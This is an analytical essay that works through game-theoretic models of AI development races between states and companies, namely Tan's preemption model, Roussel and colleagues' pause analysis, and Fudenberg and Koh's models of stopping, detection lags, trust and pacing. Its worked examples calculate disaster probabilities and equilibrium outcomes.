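In Tan's model, a state that holds back does not make a disaster less likely, because its rival deploys instead and is no safer. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues changed this assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) and found that restraint is rational if the disaster would be bad enough. In their model, two states compete to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all economically important tasks. Each state either races or pauses to work on safety. The chance of disaster is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

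Suppose the states are evenly matched, the loser gets nothing and luck plays only a small part. We calculate from Roussel and colleagues' formulas that both states race if the harm from a disaster is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each state does better to match its rival, pausing if the rival pauses and racing if the rival races, as in the coordination problem described earlier. Above 8.9 times, a state should pause even if its rival races.

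The loss from a disaster doesn't cancel here because a state that pauses still has an 18% chance of beating a rival that races, and its AI is safe if it wins. Pausing reduces the chance of disaster from 15% to about 12%. This small reduction outweighs the lower chance of winning if a disaster would be bad enough. But 18% is a generous assumption for a state that has paused. If its chance of winning were zero, the loss would cancel as it does in Tan's model, and no disaster would be bad enough to justify pausing while the rival races. The result therefore seems to support careful development more than a complete halt by one side.

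Greater danger can also restrain developers who can watch each other and stop. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), high risk rules out perpetual racing in one of Fudenberg and Koh's models.

### Developers who think they are safer than their rivals

So far, the two states have been equally likely to deploy safely. Tan also considers a state that thinks its own precautions are better than its rival's. If the follower gets nothing, the advantage of leading over following becomes

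own q × V − I + D × (own q − rival's q).

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". It is the harm a state expects to prevent by deploying before a more careless rival, and it grows with D.

Suppose a state estimates its own chance of deploying safely at 50% and its rival's at 40%. With D at 300, following is now worth −180, so leading is better by 70 instead of 40. With D at 600, leading is better by 100. The preemption threshold is now below zero, so the state would rather deploy first than second even if AGI were worth nothing to it. When D is 300, a safety advantage of just over three percentage points would be enough to bring the threshold to zero.

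The saviour premium still matters when it is possible that neither state will deploy. A state that thinks itself ten points safer than its rival should deploy if it puts the chance of the rival deploying above 61% when D is 300, or above 72% when D is 600. A larger D makes the state more hesitant, but the required probability never exceeds 83%, whereas for equally careful states it approaches 100%. By this calculation, which is again ours, a state with this ten-point advantage that was 90% sure its rival would deploy would do so itself, however terrible the disaster might be.

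Each state may believe that it is the more careful one, and at least one of them must be wrong. Tan points out that those most worried about disaster, and most distrustful of their rivals, then have the strongest reason to hurry. He finds this reasoning in several AI companies, including xAI, which Elon Musk founded to counter competitors whose AI he considered misaligned. Askell and Carlsmith express similar reasoning in *Claude's Constitution*, a document about how Anthropic wants its AI models to behave. They call the company's work a bet that, "if powerful AI is coming regardless", the world is better off with safety-focused developers at the frontier than with less careful ones.

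That sentence combines the two beliefs that make the saviour premium so powerful, namely that somebody will build the technology and that others would build it less safely. But it is an argument for staying at the frontier, and doesn't show that Anthropic would deploy a system it expected to do more harm than good.

Tan argues that a warning shot, meaning a serious but survivable AI accident, would not restrain rivals as people often hope unless it also led governments to change the payoffs. In Tan's view, the accident would only raise developers' estimates of D, so equally careful rivals would race as before and self-styled saviours would hurry. This conclusion seems too strong, because an accident might also convince developers that safe deployment is much less likely than they had thought, which would raise the preemption threshold. And if it visibly frightened everyone, each developer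 would have less reason to expect the others to deploy.

### Why a larger loss deters nuclear war

Tan contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff, in which a larger loss does deter. A state that strikes first has some chance of destroying its enemy's weapons before they can be used, and otherwise suffers retaliation. If it doesn't strike, the peace continues, and Tan values this at 0. Striking is therefore worthwhile only if

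V > (I + (1 − q) × D) ÷ q,

where V is now the value of a successful strike and q its probability of success. With the same numbers as before, the threshold is 320, and doubling D raises it to 620. If the chance of success were only 10%, the threshold would be 2,800.

This is the same formula as the break-even threshold for AGI when the follower gets nothing. The two cases differ only in what happens to a state that waits, because Tan assumes that a nuclear rival will hold back and that an AGI rival will deploy. If these assumptions were swapped, a state that expected a nuclear attack might strike first to prevent it, and a state that expected no one to deploy AGI would wait until it could break even.

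Tan has a reason for treating the rivals differently. A nuclear power that can still retaliate after an attack gives its enemy a strong reason not to begin one. He argues that nobody could retaliate against a state whose AGI had worked, because that state would dominate all the others. In the AGI example, however, a state that deploys faces an expected loss of 150, three times its expected winnings of 50. The danger of the technology could then restrain both states much as the threat of retaliation restrains nuclear powers.

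That would work only if the states judged the danger similarly and each knew that the other did. A rival that put the chance of safe deployment at 90% would expect to gain 50 by deploying, and a state that suspected its rival was that confident would have reason to deploy first.

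## When do rivals who can see each other stop?

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that develop a dangerous technology continuously and can stop at any moment. Each company sees immediately when the other stops, so unlike the states in Tan's model, neither has to guess what its rival is doing. This usually brings the race to an end, but the end can come so late that disaster is the more likely outcome.

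Both companies start with a capability of zero and advance at the same speed, say one unit a year. Their only decision is when to stop, and a company that stops can't start again. Fudenberg and Koh justify ruling out a restart by arguing that rebuilding the necessary teams and infrastructure may be too costly. A company's profits rise with its own capability and fall as its rival's grows. A company that has stopped keeps earning profits from the technology it already has, but they shrink if its rival carries on.

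The hazard rate depends only on the frontier, and it falls to zero once both companies have stopped. If only one stops, the other keeps advancing the frontier, and both remain in danger. It is as if disaster strikes when the frontier crosses an unknown threshold, so any capability the companies have already reached without a disaster must be safe, and the danger comes only from advancing further.

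### When another step is worth the danger

Suppose a company earns 100 a year and discounts the future at 10% a year. If it stops and the danger ends, its future profits are worth 1,000. One more month of development would raise its profits by 2% for good, which is worth 20. If that month carries a 1% chance of disaster, the expected loss is about 10, so the company should carry on. If the chance is 3%, the expected loss is about 30, so it should stop.

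The general rule is to continue as long as

proportional growth in profit from one's own progress > hazard rate.

The rule doesn't depend on the discount rate, because a company keeps earning while it develops, so another month of development doesn't delay its earnings. It doesn't depend on the level of profit either, because a company that earns ten times as much has ten times as much to gain or lose from another step.

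To apply the rule, a company has to predict its rival's behavior, because its profits depend on both companies' capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh use an optimistic prediction as their benchmark, in which a company level with its rival assumes the rival will stay where it is. The racing ceiling is the first capability at which even this company would stop. In the July version of their paper, they describe the company as one that "persistently but mistakenly believes its rival is about to stop". While both companies are advancing, a company that reasons this way overestimates what another step will earn, because the rival's progress cancels part of the gain.

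### Why neither company passes the ceiling

The proof works backward from the last company still developing. Suppose A has reached the ceiling and B has already stopped, either there or earlier. The assumption that B will stay put is now correct. Another step isn't worth the danger to A if B is level with it, and it is worth even less if B is behind, because Fudenberg and Koh assume that progress never adds proportionally more to profits when the rival is weaker. Further steps would be even less worthwhile, so A stops at once.

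Now suppose both companies are still developing when they reach the ceiling. If A stops, B sees this and is in the position just described, so B stops too. The danger is over and the two companies are equals. If A continues, its best possible outcome is to pull ahead while B stays put, and even that isn't worth the danger. B may instead keep advancing, which would reduce A's profits and could prolong the danger. A therefore does better by stopping, and so does B, so the frontier can't pass the ceiling in any equilibrium.

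The same argument works for more than two companies. Each company that stops knows that the others will see it stop and that fewer will be left in the race, until the last one has no reason to go on. This reasoning solved the earlier coordination problem with a 40% chance of disaster, where A chose first and B copied A.

The proof requires A to be sure that B will notice the stop immediately and respond sensibly. It also relies on stops being permanent, an assumption that Fudenberg and Koh dropped in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*.

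### The floor

The frontier also has a lowest possible value in equilibrium, which is the capability at which a company would stop if its rival were stuck at zero. Fudenberg and Koh call such a company a monopolist. The last company to stop has a rival with a capability of at least zero, so it gains at least as much from another step as the monopolist would, and it goes at least as far.

The companies would not stop together before the floor, which is the only remaining possibility. If A expected B to stop at a particular moment, A would gain by continuing alone for a while, and B would reason in the same way.

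### A contest with numbers

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each company's profit is a prize multiplied by the company's market share. The prize grows by 0.3, or 30%, a year as the company advances. The share depends on the gap between the two companies' capabilities. Companies that are level have half the market each, a company one unit ahead has 73%, and one two units ahead has 88%. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows at a rate of 0.4.

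A company gains from another step in two ways. Its prize grows at a rate of 0.3, and its share grows in proportion to what its rival still holds. When the two are level, the second gain is 0.5, so the total is 0.8. The ceiling is where the hazard reaches the same figure:

0.2 × e^(0.4 × t) = 0.8, which gives t = 3.47.

As the gap widens, the rival's share shrinks, and so does the monopolist's gain from taking more of it. The floor is a gap of 1.91, where the monopolist has 87% of the market and the hazard catches up with the total gain.

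If the companies could agree on a stopping date and keep to it, they would do best to stop at a capability of 1.01. When both advance together, neither gains any share, so their profits grow at only 0.3, and the hazard reaches 0.3 at that capability. A single company that owned the whole market would stop there too.

We find the chance of disaster by adding up the hazard over the whole race. By the time the companies reach the ceiling, the total is 1.5, so the chance that disaster has struck is 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78%. We calculated the figures below from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas. The payoffs assume a starting prize of 1 a year and a discount rate of 10%.

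| Where both companies stop | Capability | Hazard at that point (per year) | Chance of disaster by then | Payoff to each company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0.20 | 0% | 5.00 |
| Best common stop | 1.01 | 0.30 | 22% | 5.27 |
| Floor | 1.91 | 0.43 | 44% | 5.03 |
| Racing ceiling | 3.47 | 0.80 | 78% | 3.64 |

With these numbers, the companies go all the way to the ceiling in every equilibrium, so a race that stops in finite time can still be very unsafe. Racing also leaves the companies themselves worse off, since each expects 3.64 at the start and would have had 5.00 if neither had begun. The table leaves out harm to outsiders, who would presumably want the companies to stop earlier than 1.01.

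Companies with a perfect view of each other can't do better because if one stops early, its rival continues and takes some of its market share. Suppose A stops at a capability of 1, close to the best common stopping point. A can no longer respond, so B continues to 2.33 to gain more of the market, and A's share falls from 50% to 21%. The chance of disaster is 54%, much lower than the 78% at the ceiling, but A's payoff is only 1.87, about half of what it would get by staying in the race to the end.

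The game therefore changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination problem at the ceiling. Being able to see each other helps rivals only after that point, and by then the companies in this example have already taken most of the risk.

### What moves the ceiling

Competition for market share causes most of the risk. If each company still chose its own stopping point but kept half the market whatever it did, the floor and the ceiling would both fall to 1.01, and the chance of disaster would be 22% instead of 78%.

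A more dangerous technology can be less likely to end in disaster, because the companies stop sooner. If the hazard starts at 0.4 instead of 0.2, the ceiling drops to 1.73 and the chance of disaster by then is 63%. If it starts at 0.8 or more, the companies never begin. Slower growth in the hazard can make disaster more likely, because the companies may continue for longer. If the hazard starts at 0.2 but grows at half the original rate, the ceiling doubles to 6.93 and the chance of disaster by then is 95%.

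Rivals who can see each other are guaranteed to stop in finite time only if the danger eventually outgrows the profit from further progress. If the hazard were 0.25 a year and never rose, the 0.3 growth in the prize would always exceed it. Both companies would then race until disaster came, however well they could see each other, because neither would ever want to stop, even if the other had.

How far the companies go also depends on the kind of competition. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two manufacturers develop technology that makes production cheaper. The hazard is a constant 0.5 a year, and at the start the most any customer would pay is five times the cost of making one unit. The floor is 0.51 and the ceiling 0.59, so we calculate a chance of disaster between 23% and 25%, even though the hazard begins at more than twice its level in the contest for market share. Each further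 cut in costs brings a smaller gain, so the manufacturers soon have little reason to continue.

A larger market makes these manufacturers more cautious. If customers would pay up to eight times the initial cost, the ceiling falls to 0.12 and the chance of disaster to about 6%. The companies already earn wide margins, so cheaper production adds proportionally less to their profits. This result depends on the assumption that progress only lowers costs. Better AI might also create products that nobody could sell before, and profits could then keep growing quickly in a rich market.

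### Who stops first

Fudenberg and Koh show that in every equilibrium, either both companies stop together at the ceiling, or one stops below it and the other follows later, also below it. One company can't stop early and leave the other to continue to the ceiling, because the early stopper would have done better by waiting.

A company that stops first chooses when to stop knowing how its rival will respond. Stopping earlier lowers the danger sooner but gives up more of the market. If a company does better by stopping together with its rival at the ceiling than by stopping first at any earlier point, both go to the ceiling in every equilibrium, as in the contest above.

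This comparison settles the matter, though the reason isn't obvious. A company might stop early because it feared that its rival would stop later, at a moment that suited the company even less. But the rival would choose that moment only if it had a similar fear about a still later one. Each fear depends on another about a moment closer to the ceiling, and at the ceiling there is no later moment to fear, so none of the fears is justified.

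The outcome changes when small differences in capability matter more. Suppose a lead of one unit brings 95% of the market instead of 73% (a share sensitivity of 3 instead of 1). The ceiling then rises to 5.49, where the chance of disaster is 98%. We calculate that if one company is expected to stop first, it stops at about 3.9 and its rival at about 4.2, where the chance of disaster is 89%. The first company ends up with only about a quarter of the market, but its payoff is 2.12, compared with 1.90 if both had gone to the ceiling.

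A more sensitive market has two opposing effects on when companies stop. A company that falls behind loses more, which discourages either from stopping first. But once one stops, the other quickly captures most of the market, has little left to win, and stops soon afterwards. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the second effect dominates above a sensitivity of about 1.8, and the companies then stop at different times.

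The company that stops second does better, because it faces the same danger and has the stronger technology. The model has an equilibrium for each order of stopping, so it doesn't determine which of two identical companies will stop first. The bounds on the frontier can also be wide. At a sensitivity of 3, the chance of disaster is 31% at the floor, which is about 1.4, and 98% at the ceiling. Knowing only that the frontier will end up between these bounds would be of little use to a regulator.

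### When both companies add to the danger

So far the hazard has depended only on the leading technology. Two laboratories running dangerous experiments may well be riskier than one, and an appendix to *Racing to Ruin* allows for this. The companies still never pass a ceiling, which is the point where the hazard from a single active company outweighs the gain from going further. The extra danger when both are active doesn't lower this ceiling.

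This is because the proof begins with the last company in the race, which considers only the danger it creates alone. In the contest for market share, suppose that two active companies are twice as dangerous as one and that the earlier figures describe one company's hazard. The ceiling stays at 3.47, but if both companies went that far, the chance of disaster would be 95%.

Stopping first could also backfire in this case. In the July version, Fudenberg and Koh conjectured, but did not prove, that a company's exit might embolden the ones that remain by making their own progress less dangerous to them.

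### When finished technology stays dangerous

The baseline model optimistically assumes that all danger ends when development does. If the hazard instead stays where it was when the last company stopped, disaster is bound to come eventually, and stopping only delays it. The average wait is 3.3 years if the hazard stays at 0.3 a year and 1.25 years if it stays at 0.8.

A company faces today's hazard whether or not it stops, so the only downside of another step is the increase in the hazard. Suppose again that a company earns 100 a year and has a discount rate of 10%. A further step would permanently raise its profits by 5% and the annual hazard by one percentage point. For simplicity, the step takes no time. The value of stopping now is 100 ÷ (0.10 + today's hazard), and the value of taking one more step and then stopping is 105 ÷ (0.11 + today's hazard).

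| Hazard today (per year) | Value of stopping now | Value after one more step |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 955 |
| 10% | 500 | 500 |
| 40% | 200 | 206 |

A company that is safe today refuses the step, while a company that already faces a 40% hazard takes it. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. The future is worth so little to a company in great danger that a bit more danger hardly matters.

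The new rule is to continue as long as

proportional growth in profit from one's own progress > yearly rise in the hazard ÷ (discount rate + hazard).

A hazard that is severe but has stopped rising can't end the race, because the right-hand side is then zero and any increase in profit is worth having. Adding the same amount to the hazard at every capability level shrinks the right-hand side and so raises the ceiling, whereas in the baseline model it lowers the ceiling. The discount rate now matters too, because impatient companies value the future less and so go further.

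The contest for market share shows how much can depend on this assumption. Its hazard grows at a rate of 0.4, so the right-hand side of the new rule is always below 0.4. A company that is level with its rival still gains 0.8 from another step, so the ceiling of 3.47 disappears. No level of danger would make two level companies stop together. They wouldn't necessarily race forever, though, since one might stop first and the other might stop once it was far enough ahead.

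Which version is more realistic depends on the disaster. Fudenberg and Koh give two examples of dangerous thresholds. One is AI that becomes able to improve itself rapidly and escapes human control, and the other is AI that enables malicious people to build a deadly pathogen. The first seems to fit the baseline model fairly well if the escape would happen during development. The second fits the persistent version better, because people could keep trying to misuse an AI system long after its developer stopped improving it. Two companies worried about such misuse would gain much less from halting development unless they also restricted or withdrew the systems they had already released.

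## When does racing forever become an equilibrium?

Rivals are sure to stop by the racing ceiling only if each learns immediately when the other stops and knows that the other is willing to stop. Fudenberg and Koh relax these assumptions one at a time. They find that companies may race until disaster strikes if they are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, and inevitably will if they have enough doubt that a rival is willing to stop. Both results appear in the July and August 2026 versions of *Racing to Ruin*, and MIT's *Working Papers* page lists a further revision from November.

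### Stopping before the rival notices

Suppose company A stops developing and company B finds out only after a random detection lag. The news rate is the chance per unit of time that B finds out, given that it hasn't done so yet. If the news rate is 0.5 a year, the average lag is 1 ÷ 0.5, or two years. News is never false, so a company can't fake a stop. But silence could mean either that A is still developing or that news of its stop hasn't reached B.

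During the lag, A's technology stands still while B's improves, so A's profits shrink. A also remains exposed to disaster until B finds out and stops too.

Fudenberg and Koh work through an example in which all the rates are constant. They don't specify a unit of time, so the rates here are given per year for convenience. The discount rate is 0.1 a year. The hazard rate is 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster within the first year. A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5 a year, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25 a year.

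The hazard exceeds the gain from a company's own progress, so the companies are past the racing ceiling from the start. If news were instant, both would stop immediately, so any racing comes from the delay in news.

(These numbers break one of Fudenberg and Koh's own conditions, that the discount rate should exceed 0.25, the rate at which profits grow when both companies advance. As Fudenberg and Koh explain in their later paper on pausing and resuming, the condition keeps payoffs finite even in a race without disasters. Here the hazard keeps them finite, so nothing goes wrong.)

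For a company that now earns 1 a year, the value of each course of action is 1 divided by the sum of the rates at which the company's expected profits shrink under that course.

Both stop: 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10

Both race forever: 1 ÷ (0.1 + 1 − 0.5 + 0.25) = 1.18

A stops and B never finds out: 1 ÷ (0.1 + 1 + 0.25) = 0.74

If both companies stop, only discounting reduces the value of future profits. If both race, the hazard and the rival's progress also reduce it, though a company's own progress partly offsets this. A company that stops alone still faces the hazard and the rival's progress, but has no progress of its own to offset them.

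Now suppose that B finds out at a news rate of n. While A waits, it earns 1 a year and has a chance of n a year of reaching a joint stop, which is worth 10 times its profits at that moment. The value of stopping first is therefore

(1 + 10 × n) ÷ (1.35 + n).

This rises from 0.74 when news never arrives towards 10 when it arrives immediately. It equals 1.18, the value of racing, when n is 1/15, or an average lag of 15 years. Fudenberg and Koh give the general formula for this critical news rate:

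discount rate × own gain ÷ (hazard − own gain + rival's erosion).

With the numbers above, that is 0.1 × 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or 1/15.

At slower news rates, racing forever is an equilibrium. If A expects B to race until B hears that A has stopped, A does better by racing than by stopping. The profits at stake change from year to year, but the relative values of racing and stopping stay the same, so A makes the same choice every year. B reasons the same way, so neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

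If the lag is fifteen years and the average wait for disaster is one year, we calculate that B would have only a 1 in 16 chance of finding out that A had stopped before disaster struck. Even at those odds, stopping first is as good as racing, because a joint stop is worth so much more than racing or stopping alone.

Stopping together immediately is an equilibrium however slowly news arrives, because if A expects B to stop today without waiting for news, A does best by stopping today too. But the companies can get stuck in the racing equilibrium, because neither gains by stopping first.

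A more dangerous technology makes stopping first more attractive. If the hazard were 5.25 a year instead of 1, stopping first would beat racing even with an average lag of nearly 100 years. Impatience and a larger gain from progress make it less attractive. Stronger erosion of profits by the rival makes it more attractive. A company that stops first suffers this erosion only until its rival finds out, whereas two companies that race forever keep eroding each other's profits until disaster comes.

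If the hazard kept rising without limit, as in the earlier contest for market share, instead of staying constant, then by our calculation racing forever would not be an equilibrium at any news rate above zero. A company close to disaster loses very little by stopping, and it gains more from even a small chance that its rival will notice in time. This is limited comfort, because disaster may be almost certain to strike before the hazard gets that high.

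### A short war of attrition

When news travels faster than the critical rate, every equilibrium in this example ends with both companies stopping in finite time. Each would still prefer the other to stop first. If A has just stopped and B doesn't know it, B's profits grow at a rate of 0.5 until the news arrives and B stops. B's position is worth

(1 + 10 × n) ÷ (0.6 + n).

At a news rate of 0.5, this comes to 5.45, while A's position is worth only 3.24. Each company therefore has a reason to hold out, and the game becomes a war of attrition.

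Faster news shrinks the advantage of stopping second. It is 2.21 at a news rate of 0.5, 0.63 at a rate of 10 (an average lag of about five weeks), and 0.07 at a rate of 100 (an average lag of under four days). When the news rate n is high, the advantage is roughly 7.5 ÷ n.

The loss from holding out doesn't shrink. A joint stop is worth 10 today, and its expected value falls at a rate of 7.5 a year while both companies carry on. In Maynard Smith's contest between animals, each animal gave up at a rate equal to the loss from waiting divided by the prize. Here the loss is 7.5 a year and the prize is 7.5 ÷ n, so each company gives up at a rate of about n, the rate at which news travels. The contest therefore lasts roughly as long as a typical detection lag. If the average lag is four days, the companies waste only a few days.

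Fudenberg and Koh also prove a version of this result for a wide range of profits and hazards, but that version requires much faster news. Applied to the example, their general formula guarantees an end to the race only when the news rate is above about 18, or an average lag of less than three weeks. At a news rate of 100, it guarantees that the companies overshoot the ceiling by no more than about 0.18 years of development on average. The 15-year threshold therefore depends on the constant rates in this example, and a regulator shouldn't assume that a similar lag would be harmless elsewhere.

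### A rival that may never stop

So far, each company has known that the other would stop if it heard the right news. Fudenberg and Koh now suppose that each company may be a type that never stops, whatever it learns. They call this type "crazy" and borrow the idea from a 1982 model of predation by the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson. A sane company would behave the same way if it didn't believe in the danger or if its government wouldn't let it stop. Trust is the probability that a company assigns to its rival being willing to stop.

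A willing company can now try to coordinate in two ways. It can stop first and hope that its rival follows when the news arrives, or both companies can stop on the same date without waiting for news. The second way creates a new temptation to race past the date and stop only after hearing that the rival has stopped.

The payoffs below are for a news rate of 0.5. In the first two rows, a willing rival races until it hears news. In the last two, it stops on the common date.

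| Plan | Rival is willing to stop | Rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Race forever | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Stop first | 3.24 | 0.74 |
| Stop on the common date | 10 | 0.74 |
| Race on and wait for proof | 5.45 | 1.18 |

Stopping first gains 2.07 over racing if the rival is willing to stop and loses 0.44 if it isn't, so it is worthwhile if trust is above about 17%. Stopping on the common date gains 4.55 over waiting for proof if the rival is willing and also loses 0.44 if it isn't, so trust of about 9% is enough. We calculated these percentages from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, which express trust as odds.

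The two thresholds divide trust into three zones. When trust is below 9%, neither way of coordinating works, and every equilibrium is a race to ruin, even if both companies are willing to stop. Random stopping dates don't help, because a company does better by waiting for news than by stopping, whatever date a willing rival might choose.

Between 9% and 17%, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria. A company would stop on a common date if it expected a willing rival to do the same, but it wouldn't stop first.

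Above 17%, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because each company would rather stop first. Stopping together immediately still is one. The companies might also fall into a war of attrition in which each stops at a random time and may never stop at all. Fudenberg and Koh show that two willing companies both hold out forever with a probability of at most

(odds needed to stop first ÷ actual odds)².

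The odds are the chance that the rival is willing divided by the chance that it isn't. The 17% threshold corresponds to odds of 0.21 and 50% trust to odds of 1, so at 50% trust the probability is at most 0.21², or about 4%. The maximum is about 40% at 25% trust and 0.3% at 80% trust.

The square arises because both companies have to hold out. With 50% trust, suppose a willing B had more than a 21% chance of never stopping first. However long A waited, the odds that B was willing but still racing would stay above 0.21, so stopping first would remain worth the risk. A would then be sure to stop eventually, and B would stop once it found out. For the race to last forever, each company's chance of holding out must therefore be 21% or less, so the chance that both hold out is at most 21% squared.

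This 4% applies only if both companies are willing to stop. A company that never stops makes disaster certain, whatever its rival does. If trust of 50% is accurate and the companies' types are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one will never stop. To bring the overall chance of disaster below 10%, at least 95% of companies would have to be willing to stop. Higher trust can keep willing companies from ruining each other, but it doesn't reduce the danger from a rival that will never stop.

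### Why faster news can hurt

Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, because a willing rival follows sooner. It also makes waiting for proof more attractive, because the company gets the proof sooner and spends less time in danger before stopping. The two effects move the trust thresholds in opposite directions. We calculated the figures below for the same example.

| Average detection lag | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
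|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 6.9% | No level is enough |
| 10 years | 6.9% | 68.2% |
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1 year | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| 6 months | 18.5% | 7.9% |
| None | 100% | 4.7% |

Ruin is certain when trust is too low to sustain either a joint stop or one company stopping first. Suppose that trust is 8.3% (odds of 0.09), one of the levels that Fudenberg and Koh consider. If the average lag is four years, the companies can stop together. If better monitoring reduces it to two years, each company would rather wait for proof than join a joint stop. Stopping first isn't worthwhile at that lag either, so both race until disaster. The joint stop fails once the lag drops below 2.3 years, but stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the lag drops below about seven months.

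Even then, the improvement is small at first. With a six-month lag, the probability that two willing companies both race forever could still be as high as 90%, and this limit falls to 30% when news is instant.

When the lag is longer than four years, the threshold for stopping together doesn't depend on it. News is then so slow that a company tempted to keep racing would do better to race a little past the common date and then stop than to wait for news. This delay loses value at a rate of 5 a year if the rival has stopped and gains 0.37 a year if the rival never will, so the company stops on time if trust is at least 6.9%.

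At the other extreme, a common stopping date is almost useless if each company can see instantly whether the other has stopped. Neither would risk stopping on that date when it could wait a moment and follow the other. They can still coordinate if one stops first, and that company loses very little if its rival is willing to follow. An agreement with very fast monitoring might therefore work better if it named the company that stops first instead of setting a date for both.

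In this example, faster news can make ruin certain only when trust is between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, at least one way of coordinating works at every news rate. But if a company's own progress raised its profits at a rate of 0.9 instead of 0.5, we calculate that the range would be about 40% to 53%, a much more ordinary level of trust.

These results don't justify secrecy in general. Without distrust, faster news never hurts in this example, since it makes stopping first more attractive and the companies can stop together anyway. Faster news can also help when companies are able to restart, because a lag between a developer's internal progress and its released models makes pacing harder to sustain. But monitoring a rival's actions doesn't show whether it would be willing to stop. In this model, a company learns this only by waiting to see whether the rival stops, so its initial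 level of trust matters a great deal. The model also leaves out how distrust can reinforce itself, as it may in an arms race.

### How much depends on the numbers

With Fudenberg and Koh's numbers, ruin is certain only under extreme distrust, though it is also possible when news is slow. The main reason is that a joint stop is worth 8.5 times as much as racing, so a company should try for one even if it will probably fail.

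The companies would need more trust if a joint stop were less valuable or if waiting for proof were less dangerous. The table below changes one number at a time, except in the last row, which divides the hazard and both profit rates by ten. The news rate stays at 0.5 throughout. These are again our calculations.

| Change to the example | Value of joint stop ÷ value of racing | Critical average lag | Ruin is certain if trust is below |
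|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 15 years | 9% |
| Rival's erosion 0.05 instead of 0.25 | 6.5 | 11 years | 13% |
| Discount rate 0.5 instead of 0.1 | 2.5 | 3 years | 26% |
| Hazard 0.6 instead of 1 | 4.5 | 7 years | 38% |
| Own gain 0.9 instead of 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.9 years | 51% |
| Hazard 0.1, own gain 0.05, erosion 0.025 | 1.75 | 15 years | 33% |

The hazard and the gain from progress have especially large effects. When the gain is 0.9 and the hazard is 1, another month of development is nearly worth the danger even to a company whose rival has already stopped. Such a company loses little by racing on until it has proof, so it needs a lot of trust to stop without proof. A company with a discount rate of 0.5 cares mainly about the next few years, perhaps because it is short of money, so it puts less value on the safe profits that would follow a joint stop.

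The last row may be the most relevant to a technology whose dangers are serious but not immediate. A hazard of 1 a year is extreme, since it means a 63% chance of disaster within a year, and few developers would admit to running that risk. With a hazard of 0.1, the chance is about 10% in the first year. The critical lag is still 15 years, but neither way of coordinating can work unless a company thinks its rival is at least 33% likely to be willing. At the same news rate, a much less dangerous technology therefore leaves more room for distrust to ruin both companies.

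That row also assumes that profits grow slowly. If the hazard were 0.1 and a company's own progress still raised its profits at a rate of 0.5, the companies would be below the racing ceiling, and neither faster news nor greater trust would make them stop.

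## What changes if developers can slow down and speed up again?

A company that can never restart takes a large risk by stopping first. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that can change speed at any time and immediately see what the other does. They find that the threat of renewed racing can keep both companies at a safe speed forever, but only if the danger is great enough that the companies themselves would rather not race. Even then, the companies might instead race until disaster.

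### A race against safety

Full speed is 1 and a pause is 0. The safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety knowledge can handle, rises at a constant speed between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen, and the hazard may grow with the distance between the two.

In this model, pacing means staying exactly level with the threshold. Amodei used the word in a similar sense in the September essay that Fudenberg and Koh cite at the start of their paper, where he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

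A pause protects the companies less than stopping did in the baseline model of *Racing to Ruin*. Once the frontier has passed the threshold, the companies stay in danger until safety catches up.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company's own progress at full speed raises its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. The discount rate is 3, and safety advances at half of full speed. Fudenberg and Koh don't say how long a unit of time is, so we will call it a period. If a period is ten years, the discount rate is 30% a year and a company's own progress at full speed raises its profits at 20% a year.

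When both companies pace, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5 and there is no danger. When both race, their profits grow at a rate of 1, but they face a hazard. Suppose that the hazard is 0.9, or 9% a year if a period is ten years. For a company that now earns 1 a period, the two outcomes are worth

Both pace: 1 ÷ (3 − 0.5) = 0.40

Both race: 1 ÷ (3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345

The hazard can also vary with distance above the threshold. In the original example, it is zero at the threshold and rises by about 6.41 for each unit of distance above it. Two racing companies move above the threshold at a speed of 0.5, so the hazard passes 0.9 after about 0.28 periods and keeps rising. To compare such cases, Fudenberg and Koh define the effective hazard as the constant hazard that would give racing forever from the threshold the same value as the actual hazard does. In this example, the effective hazard is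 0.9, so racing is again worth 0.345.

### The two cutoffs

If both companies switch from pacing to racing, the growth rate of their profits rises by

(1 − safety speed) × (own gain − rival's erosion) = 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5.

When the effective hazard is below 0.5, the extra growth outweighs the danger, so both companies are better off racing. Pacing forever is not an equilibrium, because each company could get more by racing, whatever the other did.

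The calculation changes for a company that expects its rival to race regardless. It will then suffer the same erosion whether it races or paces, so racing raises its growth rate by

(1 − safety speed) × own gain = 0.5 × 2 = 1.

When the effective hazard is below 1, racing is the best response to a rival that always races. The two cutoffs produce three regions.

| Effective hazard | What can happen in equilibrium |
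|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing only |

In the middle region, the companies face a coordination problem. At 0.9, both would prefer pacing (0.40) to racing (0.345), but they may still end up racing.

The lowest region isn't a prisoner's dilemma. If the hazard is 0.4, racing is worth 0.417, so neither company would sign an agreement to pace, even if a regulator could enforce it perfectly. Anyone who thinks the risk from AI is low should therefore not expect profit-seeking companies to pace voluntarily.

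A hazard is "low" here only relative to the profits at stake. If a period is ten years, a hazard of 0.4 is 4% a year, or a 33% chance of disaster in a decade. The companies accept this because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that also cared about harm to society would find it easier to pace. A government might want pacing at hazards where both companies prefer to race.

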